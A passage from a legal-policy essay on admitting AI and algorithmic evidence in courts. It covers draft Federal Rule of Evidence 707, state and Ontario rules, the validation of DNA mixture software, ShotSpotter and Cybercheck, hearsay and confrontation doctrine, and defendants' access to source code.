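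The redraft answers much of this criticism, but the expert may only have to satisfy the judge, and Roth assumes that a written statement would be enough. Jurors could then see the AI's conclusion with nobody there to cross-examine, and the note only suggests that the judge warn them that machines make mistakes. LCJ asked the committee to consider whether such evidence can be properly tested at trial. The committee also had a stricter version before it, which would have required an expert to testify in front of the jury too. Furman said that version would effectively collapse Rule 707 into Rule 702. It would let the opponent cross-examine an expert at trial, but it would also exclude a well-validated tool whenever its proponent could not afford to bring one.

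Some commenters wanted a separate standard for machines. A witness at a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules argued that judges should not have to adapt terms meant for human experts to models and algorithms. Capra replied that courts would then judge the same program by one standard when an expert relied on it and by another when no expert did. His point is convincing, and the redraft's note shows that the committee can put questions designed for machines under the existing headings.

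### Where the rule stands

Rule 707 is still a draft. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) lists evidence rules 104 and 902, but not 707, in the federal judiciary's August 2026 package of proposals. The committee deferred the redraft to its October 2026 meeting, where it also planned to discuss deepfakes. Law360's account of a stalled AI project suggests that progress on the rule has slowed.

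The committee changed the text so much that it agreed another round of public comment was needed. If that happens in 2027, the rule could take effect on 1 December 2029 at the earliest, the same date as for draft Rule 901(c). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) observes that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. It will show this only if someone records how often the problem arises.

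### State laws and Ontario's draft rules

States can act without waiting for the federal committee, but they have not agreed on an approach. Louisiana passed a law in 2025 that requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that their evidence is genuine. The law addresses fakes but does little about evidence from a genuine program that uses a poor method. A bill first introduced in the New York legislature in 2023 would go further, admitting evidence created by AI only if independent evidence substantially supported it and the proponent showed that the system was reliable and accurate.

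Maryland has a fixed rule for face recognition. Since October 2024, prosecutors there have been able to use its results to obtain a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, but only alongside other evidence, and not to prove guilt at trial. The rule spares judges a hearing on the software in every case, but until the legislature changes it, prosecutors can't use even a very accurate program to prove guilt.

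Ontario is preparing rules for its civil courts. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a committee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers sent a heavily revised draft to the province's attorney general and expected to have the revised text in November 2026. The first of the draft's two rules covers evidence that a party admits came wholly or partly from AI. A judge may require the party to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence that it is valid and reliable. The draft specifically mentions bias from unrepresentative samples and bias prohibited by Ontario's human rights law.

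This rule would be broader than Rule 707 because it would apply whether or not an expert testifies. It would also be looser because the judge could decide whether to ask for proof of reliability, while Rule 707 always requires the proponent to provide it.

Ontario has also considered prompts more closely. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of his peers, or to compare his *lack* of productivity. The two questions would produce materially different answers, so a court that sees only the answer cannot tell how far the question shaped it. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, and legal privilege arguably protects them. The draft therefore lets a party withhold its prompts from the other side, but the judge may then refuse to admit the evidence.

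The second Ontario rule covers AI material that a party does not disclose, including deepfakes. Once a judge finds that an item is undisclosed AI output, she must presume it inadmissible. This gives parties a strong incentive to disclose, but only if there is some chance that the judge will find out, so it would have no effect on a fake that nobody suspects.

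## What testing shows about particular AI tools

The usefulness of a rule requiring proof of reliability depends on how much proof is available, which varies by tool. Police already use microphones that detect gunshots and software that separates DNA mixtures, and some have used a program that was said to place suspects at crime scenes. Scientists have published dozens of studies on the DNA software, but outsiders have had almost nothing to examine on the program for placing suspects.

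### How software reads a DNA mixture

Several people may leave skin cells on one gun. A laboratory copies the DNA and measures it at about twenty places on the genome, called loci, where people often differ. Each person has two variants, or alleles, at a locus, and each allele appears as a peak on a chart. More DNA generally gives a taller peak. One person produces at most two peaks at a locus, so three people can produce up to six. In practice, some peaks overlap because people share alleles, and others are missing because someone left too few cells.

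Analysts used to sort out such mixtures by eye, and knowing other facts about a suspect could sway them. Probabilistic genotyping software uses statistics. Two programs often used in US cases are STRmix, which the New Zealand government scientist John Buckleton helped to develop, and TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. An analyst enters the peaks and an estimate of how many people contributed. The program tries many possible profiles for those people and scores each one by how well it predicts the peaks. It then calculates a likelihood ratio using the suspect's profile and a table of how common each allele is.

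Suppose one locus shows tall peaks for alleles 12 and 14 and a small peak for allele 16. The main contributor probably has 12 and 14. The minor contributor has a 16, but his other allele could be hidden under a tall peak, or he could have two 16s.

| Minor contributor's possible alleles | Score for predicting the peaks | Share of the population | Score × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 16 | 0.4 | 2% | 0.008 |
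| 14 and 16 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.016 |
| 16 and 16 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.002 |

The suspect has 12 and 16, so the score is 0.4 if he is the minor contributor. If the minor contributor is a random person instead, the average score is 0.026, the total of the last column. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.026, or about 15. The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so the result grows quickly. A ratio of only 2.4 at each of twenty loci would give about 40 million.

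### Nine cells on a pistol

*United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021), a federal appeals court opinion, describes a pistol that police found in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The program STRmix attributed 68 percent of the DNA on the pistol to one person, 25 percent to a second and 7 percent to a third. The third person's share was about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), the amount in eight or nine cells. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 49 million times more probable if Gissantaner had contributed to the mixture than if he had not.

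Scientists test DNA-analysis programs such as STRmix on mixtures they have made themselves, so they know whose DNA is in them. In one peer-reviewed study, STRmix correctly excluded 99.1 percent of 300,000 people whose DNA was not in the mixture. It wrongly identified the other 2,700 or so as possible contributors, mostly with low likelihood ratios. Judge Sutton found it reassuring that Gissantaner's ratio was much higher.

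The study shows that false matches are uncommon, but it is too small to confirm a ratio of 49 million. If the program's ratios are correct, at most one non-contributor in 49 million should score that high. Even if the real rate were a hundred times higher, a test of 300,000 people would have a better than even chance of finding no such case.

The trial judge had excluded the evidence because she thought the Michigan State Police laboratory had not shown that STRmix worked on such a small DNA contribution. The laboratory's summary of its tests did not mention any mixture like this one, and its extra data left out the likelihood ratios and false positive rates. Duke Law (2020) describes a brief in which a group of evidence scholars supported her.

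The appeals court reversed the trial judge's decision. The laboratory had tested one mixture whose smallest contributor supplied 4 percent of the DNA and another whose smallest contributor supplied only 26 picograms. The FBI had tested STRmix at similar levels, and 31 laboratories had pooled their results. Judge Sutton held that any gaps in the Michigan data were a matter for cross-examination.

One of his arguments is weak. He found it puzzling that the judge would trust STRmix's estimate of a 7 percent contribution but doubt its results for contributors that small. A program may estimate the size of a small contribution well and still leave it uncertain which alleles belong to that contributor.

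Sutton was more careful about the ratio's limits. The ratio bears on whether Gissantaner's DNA was on the gun, but not on how the DNA got there. The roommate could have transferred a few of Gissantaner's cells to the gun after a handshake.

### When two programs disagree

In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) conclude that probabilistic genotyping is the best available way to compare a person's DNA with a mixture, but that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. The ratio depends on the program's model, the laboratory's settings and the analyst's assumptions.

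One study ran STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 DNA mixtures and made 152 comparisons. In 52 percent, the programs' likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other. In 26 percent, they differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Most of these differences would not have changed an analyst's conclusion, since a ratio of a trillion and a ratio of 10 quadrillion are both overwhelming. In 14 comparisons, or 9 percent, the difference was large enough to matter. For one person in a four-person mixture, TrueAllele's ratio strongly supported exclusion and STRmix's strongly supported inclusion. The programs had treated faint and missing peaks differently.

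Settings and equipment can matter more than the choice of program. When three laboratories ran the same program on identical data files, more than 92 percent of the ratios agreed within a factor of ten. When scientists in another study ran the same samples on a rapid DNA instrument and a standard one, the ratios differed by a factor of 10 billion or more for nearly a third of the samples.

Such a disagreement arose in a federal drug case, where STRmix and TrueAllele both calculated that the DNA on a package was more probable if the defendant had not contributed to it. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that it was 24 times more probable according to STRmix, and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable according to TrueAllele. Defenders of the software reply that the programs received different input data, and that the results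 move closer together when the inputs are more alike. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a jury hears one number, and it would take 24 much less seriously than 16.7 million.

The programs disagreed more seriously in the prosecution of Oral Nicholas Hillary for the murder of a twelve-year-old boy in New York. TrueAllele's analysis of scrapings from the boy's fingernail was inconclusive. At the prosecution's request, the State Police laboratory then sent its data to the New Zealand institute behind STRmix. The court's *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (2016) records that Buckleton admitted the laboratory had never validated STRmix on its own casework samples. STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* explains that the analysts had used settings from other laboratories. The judge excluded the results and later acquitted Hillary, according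 to Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016). Cybergenetics also says that STRmix's result depended on using only some of the data, but it is a competitor of STRmix.

Courts have nevertheless usually admitted these programs. In March 2025, a New Jersey trial judge refused to exclude results from two versions of STRmix in *State v. Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025). A year later, in *United States v. Anderson*, a federal appeals court approved TrueAllele in a gun possession case. The Pennsylvania State Police laboratory had been unable to determine whether Hunter Anderson's DNA was in the mixture. TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion, and five unrelated programs gave similar ratios (Bove, 2026). This agreement is useful evidence that TrueAllele's calculation was sound. But all five programs used the same laboratory profiles, so any mistake in those profiles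 would have affected all their results.

The government's expert, who founded Cybergenetics, put the false positive rate at 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000, based on a 2014 study he conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, he estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion. Nobody has run close to that many tests, so this estimate must come from a statistical model, and it would not cover mistakes such as swapped samples. The one in 20,000 figure is a better guide because it comes from actual comparisons.

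### Listening for gunshots

ShotSpotter, made by a company now called SoundThinking, uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood to record when a bang reaches each one. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if the bang reaches one microphone a second before another, the source is about 343 metres closer to the first. Comparing arrival times at several microphones locates the source. An echo that delays one arrival by a tenth of a second makes the source seem about 34 metres further from that microphone. Software flags sounds that resemble gunfire, and an employee listens to each recording and decides whether to alert the police.

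The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome. Some alerts were duplicates for a single incident, but removing every possible duplicate would raise the 9.1 percent figure only to about 11 percent. A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller reported that police had confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled.

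*Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (Campus Safety, 2021) reports that the company claims 97 percent accuracy. That figure relies on police customers to report mistakes, so an alert that nobody complains about counts as correct. The inspector's figure depends on what officers find at the scene, so a real shot that left no casing, victim or witness is counted the same way as a firework.

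Suppose police receive 1,000 gunshot alerts, find evidence of a gun crime after 91, and report five to the company as false alarms. The company could say that 99.5 percent of its alerts were right by counting the other 904 as correct, although nobody knows what caused those sounds. A critic could say 9.1 percent by counting only the 91 alerts with evidence of a gun crime.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that the inspector general audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and relied on incomplete data. The objection is partly right. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point about drug-sniffing dogs in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). When a dog alerts in the street and police find nothing, the dog may have been wrong, or the drugs may have been well hidden or recently removed. The Court therefore preferred controlled tests, in which the trainer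 knows where the drugs are. The same reasoning undermines the 97 percent figure, which also comes from street use. A controlled test would need live gunfire at known places and times to measure missed shots, and fireworks and backfiring engines to measure false alarms.

The false alarm rate matters most when the alert is the only evidence of a shot. If police found casings, jurors have other evidence that someone fired, although the time or the number of shots may still matter. Prosecutors in Chicago used a ShotSpotter alert to support a murder charge against Michael Williams, who said that someone had fired into his car from another vehicle. His lawyers said that the software had first classified the sound as a firework, that an employee had changed this to a gunshot, and that the company had later changed the sound's recorded location. The company denied improperly altering anything. The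 defence asked for a *Frye* hearing on whether experts generally accepted the method. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence, and in July 2021 they dropped the charge, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail.

Other courts have disagreed about how closely to examine ShotSpotter evidence before trial. Nebraska's highest court upheld its admission in *State v. Hill* (2014), after a hearing on its reliability. A California appeals court ruled in *People v. Hardy* (2021) that a trial judge should not have admitted it without first holding a hearing on general acceptance. The Californian approach suits the evidence better, because at a hearing someone would have to explain how the company arrived at its accuracy figure.

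### Cybercheck and the test nobody ran

Cybercheck was a product of Global Intelligence, a Canadian company founded by Adam Mosher. Police supplied details of a suspect and a crime. By Mosher's account, the software then searched publicly available online data to build a profile of the suspect, and it could report that his devices had been in contact with a wireless network near the scene. A prosecutor without phone records could use such a report to place the suspect there.

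At the murder trial of Adarus Black in Summit County, Ohio, Mosher testified that a skilled investigator who took the report and knew the field would "come up with the exact same results". The jury convicted Black. WIRED later asked Rob Lee, a specialist at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, to check this kind of claim with his colleagues. They thought it very unlikely that some of the information came from public sources. Finding out when a phone contacted a particular network would normally require the network's logs, access to the phone, or equipment close enough to intercept the signal.

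Defence lawyers struggled to examine Cybercheck further because Mosher would not give their experts the software, which he called proprietary, according to an appeal filing described by the AI Incident Database. In 2023 an Ohio judge excluded a Cybercheck analysis after Mosher refused to disclose its method. A New York judge excluded another that year because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable or generally accepted. In April 2024, lawyers for two men charged over a fatal robbery in Akron demanded the code and accused Mosher of lying under oath about his expertise and about where courts had used the technology. He did not answer reporters' questions about the accusations, and the company declined to comment because of the pending cases.

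An examiner could have tested Cybercheck's central claim without its code by recruiting 100 volunteers, recording where their phones were one evening, and sending the company their names and one address. Fifty of the volunteers would have been at the address, and the other 50 would have been miles away. If Cybercheck placed 45 people from each group at the address, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and its reports would be worthless. If it placed 45 of the first group and one of the second there, the ratio would be about 45. Without such a test, nobody could say whether a report against Black was strong evidence or no evidence at all.

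### Why a validation figure does not travel

An overall error rate can hide poor results on difficult samples, as with the voice program that did badly on noisy calls. Butler and colleagues warn against applying an overall rate to a particular DNA mixture, because mixtures vary in how many people contributed, how much DNA each left, whether it has degraded, and how many alleles the contributors share. There are often few tests on closely similar samples, and ten such tests without a misleading result would still be consistent with a true error rate as high as about one in four.

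Developers and outsiders can also get different results without either acting dishonestly. A developer knows which settings work best, employs experienced operators and tends to test the uses it designed the tool for. An ordinary laboratory may have older instruments and new staff. A developer that finds a fault can correct it before publishing, while an independent tester reports how the product performed when tested. Developers also have a financial motive to publish the good results.

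Developers did much of the published work on the DNA programs. Judge Bove counts 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight were peer-reviewed, and the company's founder co-wrote seven of those. For STRmix, Judge Sutton mentions more than 50 peer-reviewed articles, at least two of them by people unconnected with its development. Both judges thought peer review was enough, because anonymous scientists had checked the papers. Sutton added that private companies had also developed vaccines.

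The vaccine comparison favours the critics. US drug regulators examine detailed trial data from the company before they approve a vaccine. Butler and colleagues found that the public validation data on DNA software was not detailed enough for outsiders to assess it. Some laboratories had offered to let the NIST team inspect their studies privately. The team declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.

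Two federal appeals courts have already disagreed over this gap in the data. In *United States v. Russell* (2024), one court found that a trial judge had wrongly admitted STRmix evidence without a hearing, and relied on a draft of the NIST review to conclude that the mistake mattered. Bove was not persuaded, partly because the final review dropped one of the draft's criticisms. The review kept the criticism about missing data, but he did not think admissibility required outside assessment.

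Experts could reduce the problem by claiming no more than the tests support. Suppose that none of 300,000 non-contributors in a well-matched study scored as high as the suspect. That would show that such scores occur in at most about one non-contributor in 100,000, so the expert could report a ratio of "at least 100,000" if true contributors nearly always score that high. Laboratories in England and Wales already cap reported ratios at a billion. A lower cap would rarely weaken a sound case and would spare jurors numbers in the trillions that no experiment has checked.

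### Whether anyone has to understand the program

Some programs are opaque because their calculations are too long or complex for anyone to follow, and others because their owners keep them secret. STRmix has a published method, so an expert can explain what it does even though nobody could check every step by hand. Even the developers of a large neural network cannot give such an explanation. A court can fix secrecy by ordering disclosure, as a New Jersey appeals court did for TrueAllele in *State v. Pickett* (2021).

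In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended opaque programs with a view they called computational reliabilism. They argued that a person can be justified in believing a computer's result if the process that produced it usually gives correct results, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence that the process is reliable can come from tests against known answers, checks that the result holds when the assumptions change, the program's record of successes and failures, and expert judgment.

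Courts already accept evidence that nobody can fully explain. Nobody knows exactly how a drug-sniffing dog recognises cocaine, and fingerprint examiners rely on judgments they cannot fully put into words. Explanations can also mislead. A human analyst can fluently explain a wrong conclusion, and Mosher had an explanation for Cybercheck too. The government's expert in *Anderson* said that analysts who compare DNA by eye go wrong 2 to 6 percent of the time. If he is even roughly right, a court that rejected software for being too complicated and accepted the analyst instead would convict more innocent people.

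STRmix is usually right across all the mixtures that laboratories have tested, but its results agree less with those of other programs when one contributor left very little DNA. Someone has to decide which tests resemble the case, and that takes some understanding of how the program works. An expert who knows that STRmix and TrueAllele treat faint peaks differently would know to ask for tests on faint samples, while someone who knows only the average error rate might look for tests on the same type of gun, which would matter much less.

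An explanation also helps a defendant when the program gets his case wrong. Even if the program errs in only one case in 1,000, he needs to be able to find out what went wrong in his. When STRmix and TrueAllele gave opposite answers for the four-person mixture, the researchers compared the ratios locus by locus and traced the disagreement to missing alleles and to false peaks that the copying process creates. They could not have done this with a program that returned only a final score.

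By default, the note to the redrafted Rule 707 excludes systems that nobody can explain, but strong validation studies can overcome that default. This seems right for neural networks, provided the studies cover conditions like those in the case. The tests would also need to be more varied than for a DNA program with a published method, because nobody can list in advance what might cause a neural network to make errors.

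Under the note's approach, Cybercheck would fail because it had neither an adequate explanation nor tests. ShotSpotter's maker can explain how the system locates a sound but would struggle to show how often an alert is false. STRmix would pass easily on ordinary two-person mixtures. If a person contributed eight or nine cells to a three-person mixture, a judge following the note would probably want the false positive rates that the Michigan laboratory left out. Rule 707 would not have applied to Gissantaner's case because experts testified, but a judge could ask the same questions under Rule 702.

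## Hearsay, cross-examination and access to the program

When published tests leave doubt about a program, the opposing party has to look for faults on its own. US lawyers do this with human witnesses through cross-examination, and much of the law of evidence exists to make that possible. A program can't be cross-examined, so courts have had to decide whether those rules apply to its output and what the opposing party may examine instead.

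### Why a printout is not hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. If a woman tells a police officer that a white van left her street at 2:15, the officer generally cannot repeat this in court to prove when the van left. The woman may have lied, misread the clock or remembered wrongly, and the opponent cannot question her in front of the jury. The rule has many exceptions for statements that lawmakers consider more dependable, such as routine business records.

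Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, only a person can make a statement, so the time a doorbell camera stamps on a picture of a van is not hearsay.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a laboratory had tested a driver's blood for alcohol and the drug PCP. Three technicians ran the samples through a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its chemicals, and a computer printed the results. Only the laboratory's director testified. Two of the three appeals judges held that the data came from the machine, so the technicians had made no statement on which the driver had a right to cross-examine them. The third judge thought the data were the technicians' statements, because the results depended on their work.

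*Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) describes a similar ruling in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The defendant, charged with re-entering the United States after deportation, said that the officers had arrested him in Mexico. One officer had taken a GPS reading, and Google Earth showed the coordinates as a labelled tack north of the border. The appeals court agreed that the tack asserted a location and would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it, but held that the hearsay rule did not apply because the program had placed it.

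People's words remain hearsay when a computer stores them, as with an email. An automatic result can also depend on what somebody typed. A mistake of 0.01 degrees in the latitude would have moved the tack about 1.1 kilometres north or south, which could matter a great deal near a border. The officer testified, so the defence could ask her about the reading. In English criminal cases, if a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires the party offering the output to prove that the information was accurate.

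The American classification makes sense, since a GPS receiver cannot lie or forget. But Roth points out that a designer's choice, an operator's mistake or a worn part can still make its output wrong. The court in *Lizarraga-Tirado* left such problems to the rules on authentication and judicial notice, and a proponent can authenticate an item with fairly little evidence.

### When the analyst has to testify

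The Sixth Amendment gives a defendant in a US criminal trial the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this right bars "testimonial" hearsay, which roughly means statements made mainly to provide evidence for a prosecution. The only general exception is when the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

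The Court applied this rule to laboratories in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), where prosecutors had proved that a substance was cocaine by submitting analysts' sworn certificates. It held that the analysts were witnesses and had to testify. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who tested the defendant's blood alcohol did not testify, and the laboratory sent a colleague who had neither performed nor watched the test. A machine had produced the number, but the analyst had certified that the sample arrived sealed and that he had followed the procedure. He had recently gone on unpaid leave for a reason the laboratory did not disclose. The Court held that the colleague could not testify in his place.

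Some prosecutors then relied on experts who gave an "independent opinion" based on an absent colleague's notes. *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams* (Sharp, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court rejected this in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). Elizabeth Rast had tested suspected drugs but left the laboratory before the trial. Her replacement, Greggory Longoni, read her notes, testified that she had followed the standard procedures, and gave his own opinion that one item was "a usable quantity of marijuana". Justice Kagan reasoned that his opinion helped the prosecution only if Rast's notes were true, so the prosecution was using them for their truth, which made them hearsay. Justice Alito objected that experts routinely rely on other people's data, and that a judge could tell the jury not to treat the notes as proof.

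The Court did not decide whether Rast's notes were also testimonial, as they must be for the Sixth Amendment right of confrontation to apply. Nor did it consider a laboratory where a team handles each sample and a machine produces the data.

### How courts have divided since *Smith*

Many DNA laboratories work like an assembly line. According to Sharp, 14 to 30 people may work on one case. One technician extracts the DNA, others measure and copy it, a machine produces the profile, and an analyst compares it with the defendant's.

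In April 2026 the New Mexico Court of Appeals allowed such an analyst to testify without the technicians (*State of New Mexico v. Christopher Eric Gabaldon*, 2026). She was the first person to interpret the data, and she planned to describe the process only in general terms, without claiming that anyone had followed it in this case. The court held that raw data from a machine was not testimonial. An Ohio appeals court had reached the opposite result in *State v. Hale* (2024). Two analysts had testified about their colleagues' work and based their conclusions on the colleagues' test data, so the court ruled that Hale was entitled to cross-examine the people who did the tests.

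The New Mexico analyst would not have vouched for her colleagues, so she would have avoided one of the faults in *Hale*. But a match means nothing if a technician swapped two swabs, and she still had to assume that no one had done so. The court said the defendant could challenge this assumption in cross-examination, although she could only answer that she did not know whether the swabs had been swapped.

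North Carolina's judges disagree about when an expert may testify from someone else's work. The Supreme Court of North Carolina (2025) held in *State v. Lester*, a case about phone records, that data is not a person's statement if it is truly machine-generated. NC Criminal Law's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* (2026) compares three later rulings by that court. In *State v. Holt*, an analyst had checked a colleague's data, done his own calculations and confirmed a blood-alcohol level of 0.15. The court ruled that he should not have testified, because he had not seen the sample and could not say whether it had clotted, fermented or leaked. Two weeks later, in *State v. Wise*, other judges on the same court let a supervisor rely on toxicology data from tests she had not performed. In *State v. Phillips*, the court let a nurse give an opinion based on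 a colleague's photographs, which she could examine for herself, but suggested that drug analysis and DNA tests were different. The state Supreme Court has temporarily stayed *Holt*.

Elsewhere, a Texas court accepted testimony like the supervisor's, while a Michigan court sent a case back because it could not tell what the parties meant by "raw data". Maine's highest court overturned a conviction for drug trafficking resulting in death because a toxicologist had testified about other people's tests (Ankney, 2025, *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Vacates Conviction Based on Confrontation Clause*). Law360 describes a similar reversal in Massachusetts, where a supervisor had testified in place of the analyst.

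The issue can decide a case. According to the petition to the US Supreme Court in *BJ McElveen v. State of Louisiana* (2026), the only evidence for two armed robbery convictions came from a DNA analyst speaking for absent colleagues. Another petition, *Busby v. Mississippi* (2026), involves a "technical reviewer" who testified in place of the technician who had carried out all the drug testing.

*Holt* and *Hale* follow the reasoning of *Smith* more closely, because the accuracy of the result depends on what the absent person did. Their practical value is less certain. A technician who has since handled hundreds of samples will probably not remember this one, and every day she spends in court delays other cases. If enough of the sample remains, the testifying analyst can test it again, as one did in a federal drug case in Ohio soon after *Smith*. The defence can then question someone who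 did the work, and the second test may reveal a mistake in the first.

### Proposals for testing a source that cannot answer questions

Even if every technician testified, the defence could not question the program. Roth proposes several safeguards. Independent bodies would set standards for designing and testing software used in court. The opponent would get access to the program before trial, including all its earlier results on the same evidence, and could use any inconsistent results to attack the program. Judges would warn jurors about typical errors, and some output would need corroboration, perhaps from a second program.

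Roth applies the last idea to the Hillary murder case, in which STRmix produced a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 after TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match. She argues that a rule requiring two programs to agree would have ended the case before trial. The rule would have worked well there, but it depends on having a second program that could reveal the error. Programs given the same laboratory profiles, as in Anderson's case, would share any mistake in those profiles. A product like ShotSpotter may have no comparable second program that recorded the same sound.

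Cheng and Nunn (2019), in *Beyond the Witness*, argue for a broader change, in which courts would give opponents wider access to a laboratory's process instead of a witness to cross-examine. They compare laboratories to factories. In the past, someone injured by a badly made chair could learn most by questioning the craftsman, but someone injured by a factory-made chair learns more from the factory's designs, quality checks and policies than from any one worker. They think the Supreme Court decided *Melendez-Diaz* wrongly.

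Marc Dennis, the New Jersey coordinator accused of skipping the thermometer check on breath testers, is a difficult case for this proposal. If the allegation is right, the documents describing the process would have looked perfect, because he signed certificates that the check had been done. Roth notes more generally in her reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination* (2019), that most evidence mixes routine processes with human judgment and assurances. The chemist in *Melendez-Diaz*, for example, reported a machine's result but also gave a personal assurance that the machine was clean and calibrated.

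Roth would give the opponent the maintenance records. She would allow the same kind of access when the witness is human, so that a defendant identified from a set of photographs could learn how the police had arranged them. She does not conclude that cross-examination is the answer, since a dishonest coordinator could repeat the lie in court. The best check on Dennis would probably have been an unannounced test of his machines by someone else, which neither side of this debate discusses.

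Coleman (2026) argues in *Human Confrontation* that a person must always answer for testimonial machine output. He imagines robots that collect DNA at a murder scene, drones that deliver it to an automated laboratory, and a language model that writes the report. He reasons that if the police can avoid the Confrontation Clause by replacing analysts with machines, the right to confrontation will disappear. Disclosing the code would not satisfy him, because he argues that the right also protects the defendant's dignity, which requires a human accuser to face the defendant. He would exclude the output unless the prosecution produced a "proximate witness", chosen for their involvement in the process, knowledge of it, ability to represent it and responsibility for it.

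Coleman's rule would have made no difference at Adarus Black's murder trial. Cybercheck's founder, Adam Mosher, would have met its requirements about as well as anyone could. He testified and the defence could question him, but this did not reveal whether the program worked. The rule would help more when the only witness is a technician who pressed a button, as long as courts did not accept a reviewer who merely signed the report. Coleman mentions that courts could require the machine as well as the human, which would be safer for an untested program.

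The simplest proposal is Bellin's, which would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Suppose a detective pastes the witness statements from a burglary into ChatGPT and repeats at trial ChatGPT's answer that the defendant did it. If a colleague had reached that conclusion, the detective could not have repeated it. Under Bellin's definition, ChatGPT's answer would also be hearsay, and no usual exception would fit. The prosecution would need an expert who could defend the method. According to the abstract that Solum reprints, the hearsay rules would still let in AI evidence that deserved to be admitted.

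Furman writes that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But nobody can cross-examine an absent human either, and the rule excludes that person's statement unless an exception applies. Furman's reason therefore seems to be as much an argument for Bellin's change as against it.

The exceptions are the weaker part of the proposal. Haub Advocacy notes that most of them assume a human speaker. Courts admit an excited utterance, for example, because a startled person has little time to invent a story, and an AI system cannot be startled. The business records exception is the most likely to apply. Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* describes *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, in which an insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined AI with radar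 data, and the policyholder objected that the report was hearsay. If a company produces such reports routinely, the exception could cover them even if the model is poor. The opponent would then have to show that the report was untrustworthy, whereas the redrafted Rule 707 would make the insurer prove that the method was reliable. Bellin's rule works less well for a commercial product with regular customers than for the detective and the chatbot.

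### Source code and trade secrets

Under all these proposals, the opponent still needs something to examine. The most complete record of what a program does is its source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. Developers usually resist disclosing it, arguing that the code is a trade secret and that a published description of the method is enough. In 2015 a California appeals court accepted this argument for TrueAllele in the case of Martell Chubbs, holding that he had not shown he needed the code to test the program.

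In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from a gun and a ski mask to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting. Cybergenetics, the program's maker, offered to let a defence expert read the code under supervision. The expert could take notes only by hand and would have been liable for $1 million if the material leaked. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, which would take about eight and a half working years to read at ten lines an hour, an estimate given in the case.

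The trial judge refused to order disclosure on better terms, and the appeals court reversed that decision. It considered how well expert evidence supported the request, how specific the request was, and whether a court order could protect the company's secrets. It ordered the State to provide the code and the documents on its development and testing, including bug reports and change logs, under a protective order that the trial judge would supervise. Such orders are common in civil suits between competing companies, and a murder defendant is much less likely than a competitor to copy the product. In 2023 the same court applied *Pickett* to face recognition in *State v. Arteaga*.

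The bug reports may be the most useful part of that order, because they provide a log of known errors, which the Horizon defendants lacked. They also let an expert start with the parts of the program that have failed before, instead of reading all 170,000 lines.

Earlier inspections had found discrepancies. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to give the defence the code of its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, found a function that silently dropped a locus from the calculation if the alleles detected there made up at least 97 percent of all copies in the population. Almost anyone would fit at such a locus, but about 6 percent of people carry at least one allele outside that 97 percent, and for them the locus could be evidence of innocence. The laboratory said the change was minor and has since replaced the program.

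Roth reports that an expert counted 19,500 errors in the code of the Alcotest, New Jersey's breath tester, but thought that only nine could affect a reading. Because he could not say with reasonable certainty that any of the nine had done so, the court did not exclude the results, but it ordered changes to the program. STRmix's makers have disclosed several coding errors, and said that some could only have understated the evidence against a suspect.

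An expert can find out whether a program differs from its published description by reading the code, but needs to run the program on samples with known contributors to measure how often it is wrong. Roth thinks the chance to experiment may be as important as the code. The New York program suggests that an expert needs both. Random test samples might rarely trigger the 97 percent rule, but an expert who had read the code would know to test mixtures with many alleles at one locus.

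### Licences for independent testing

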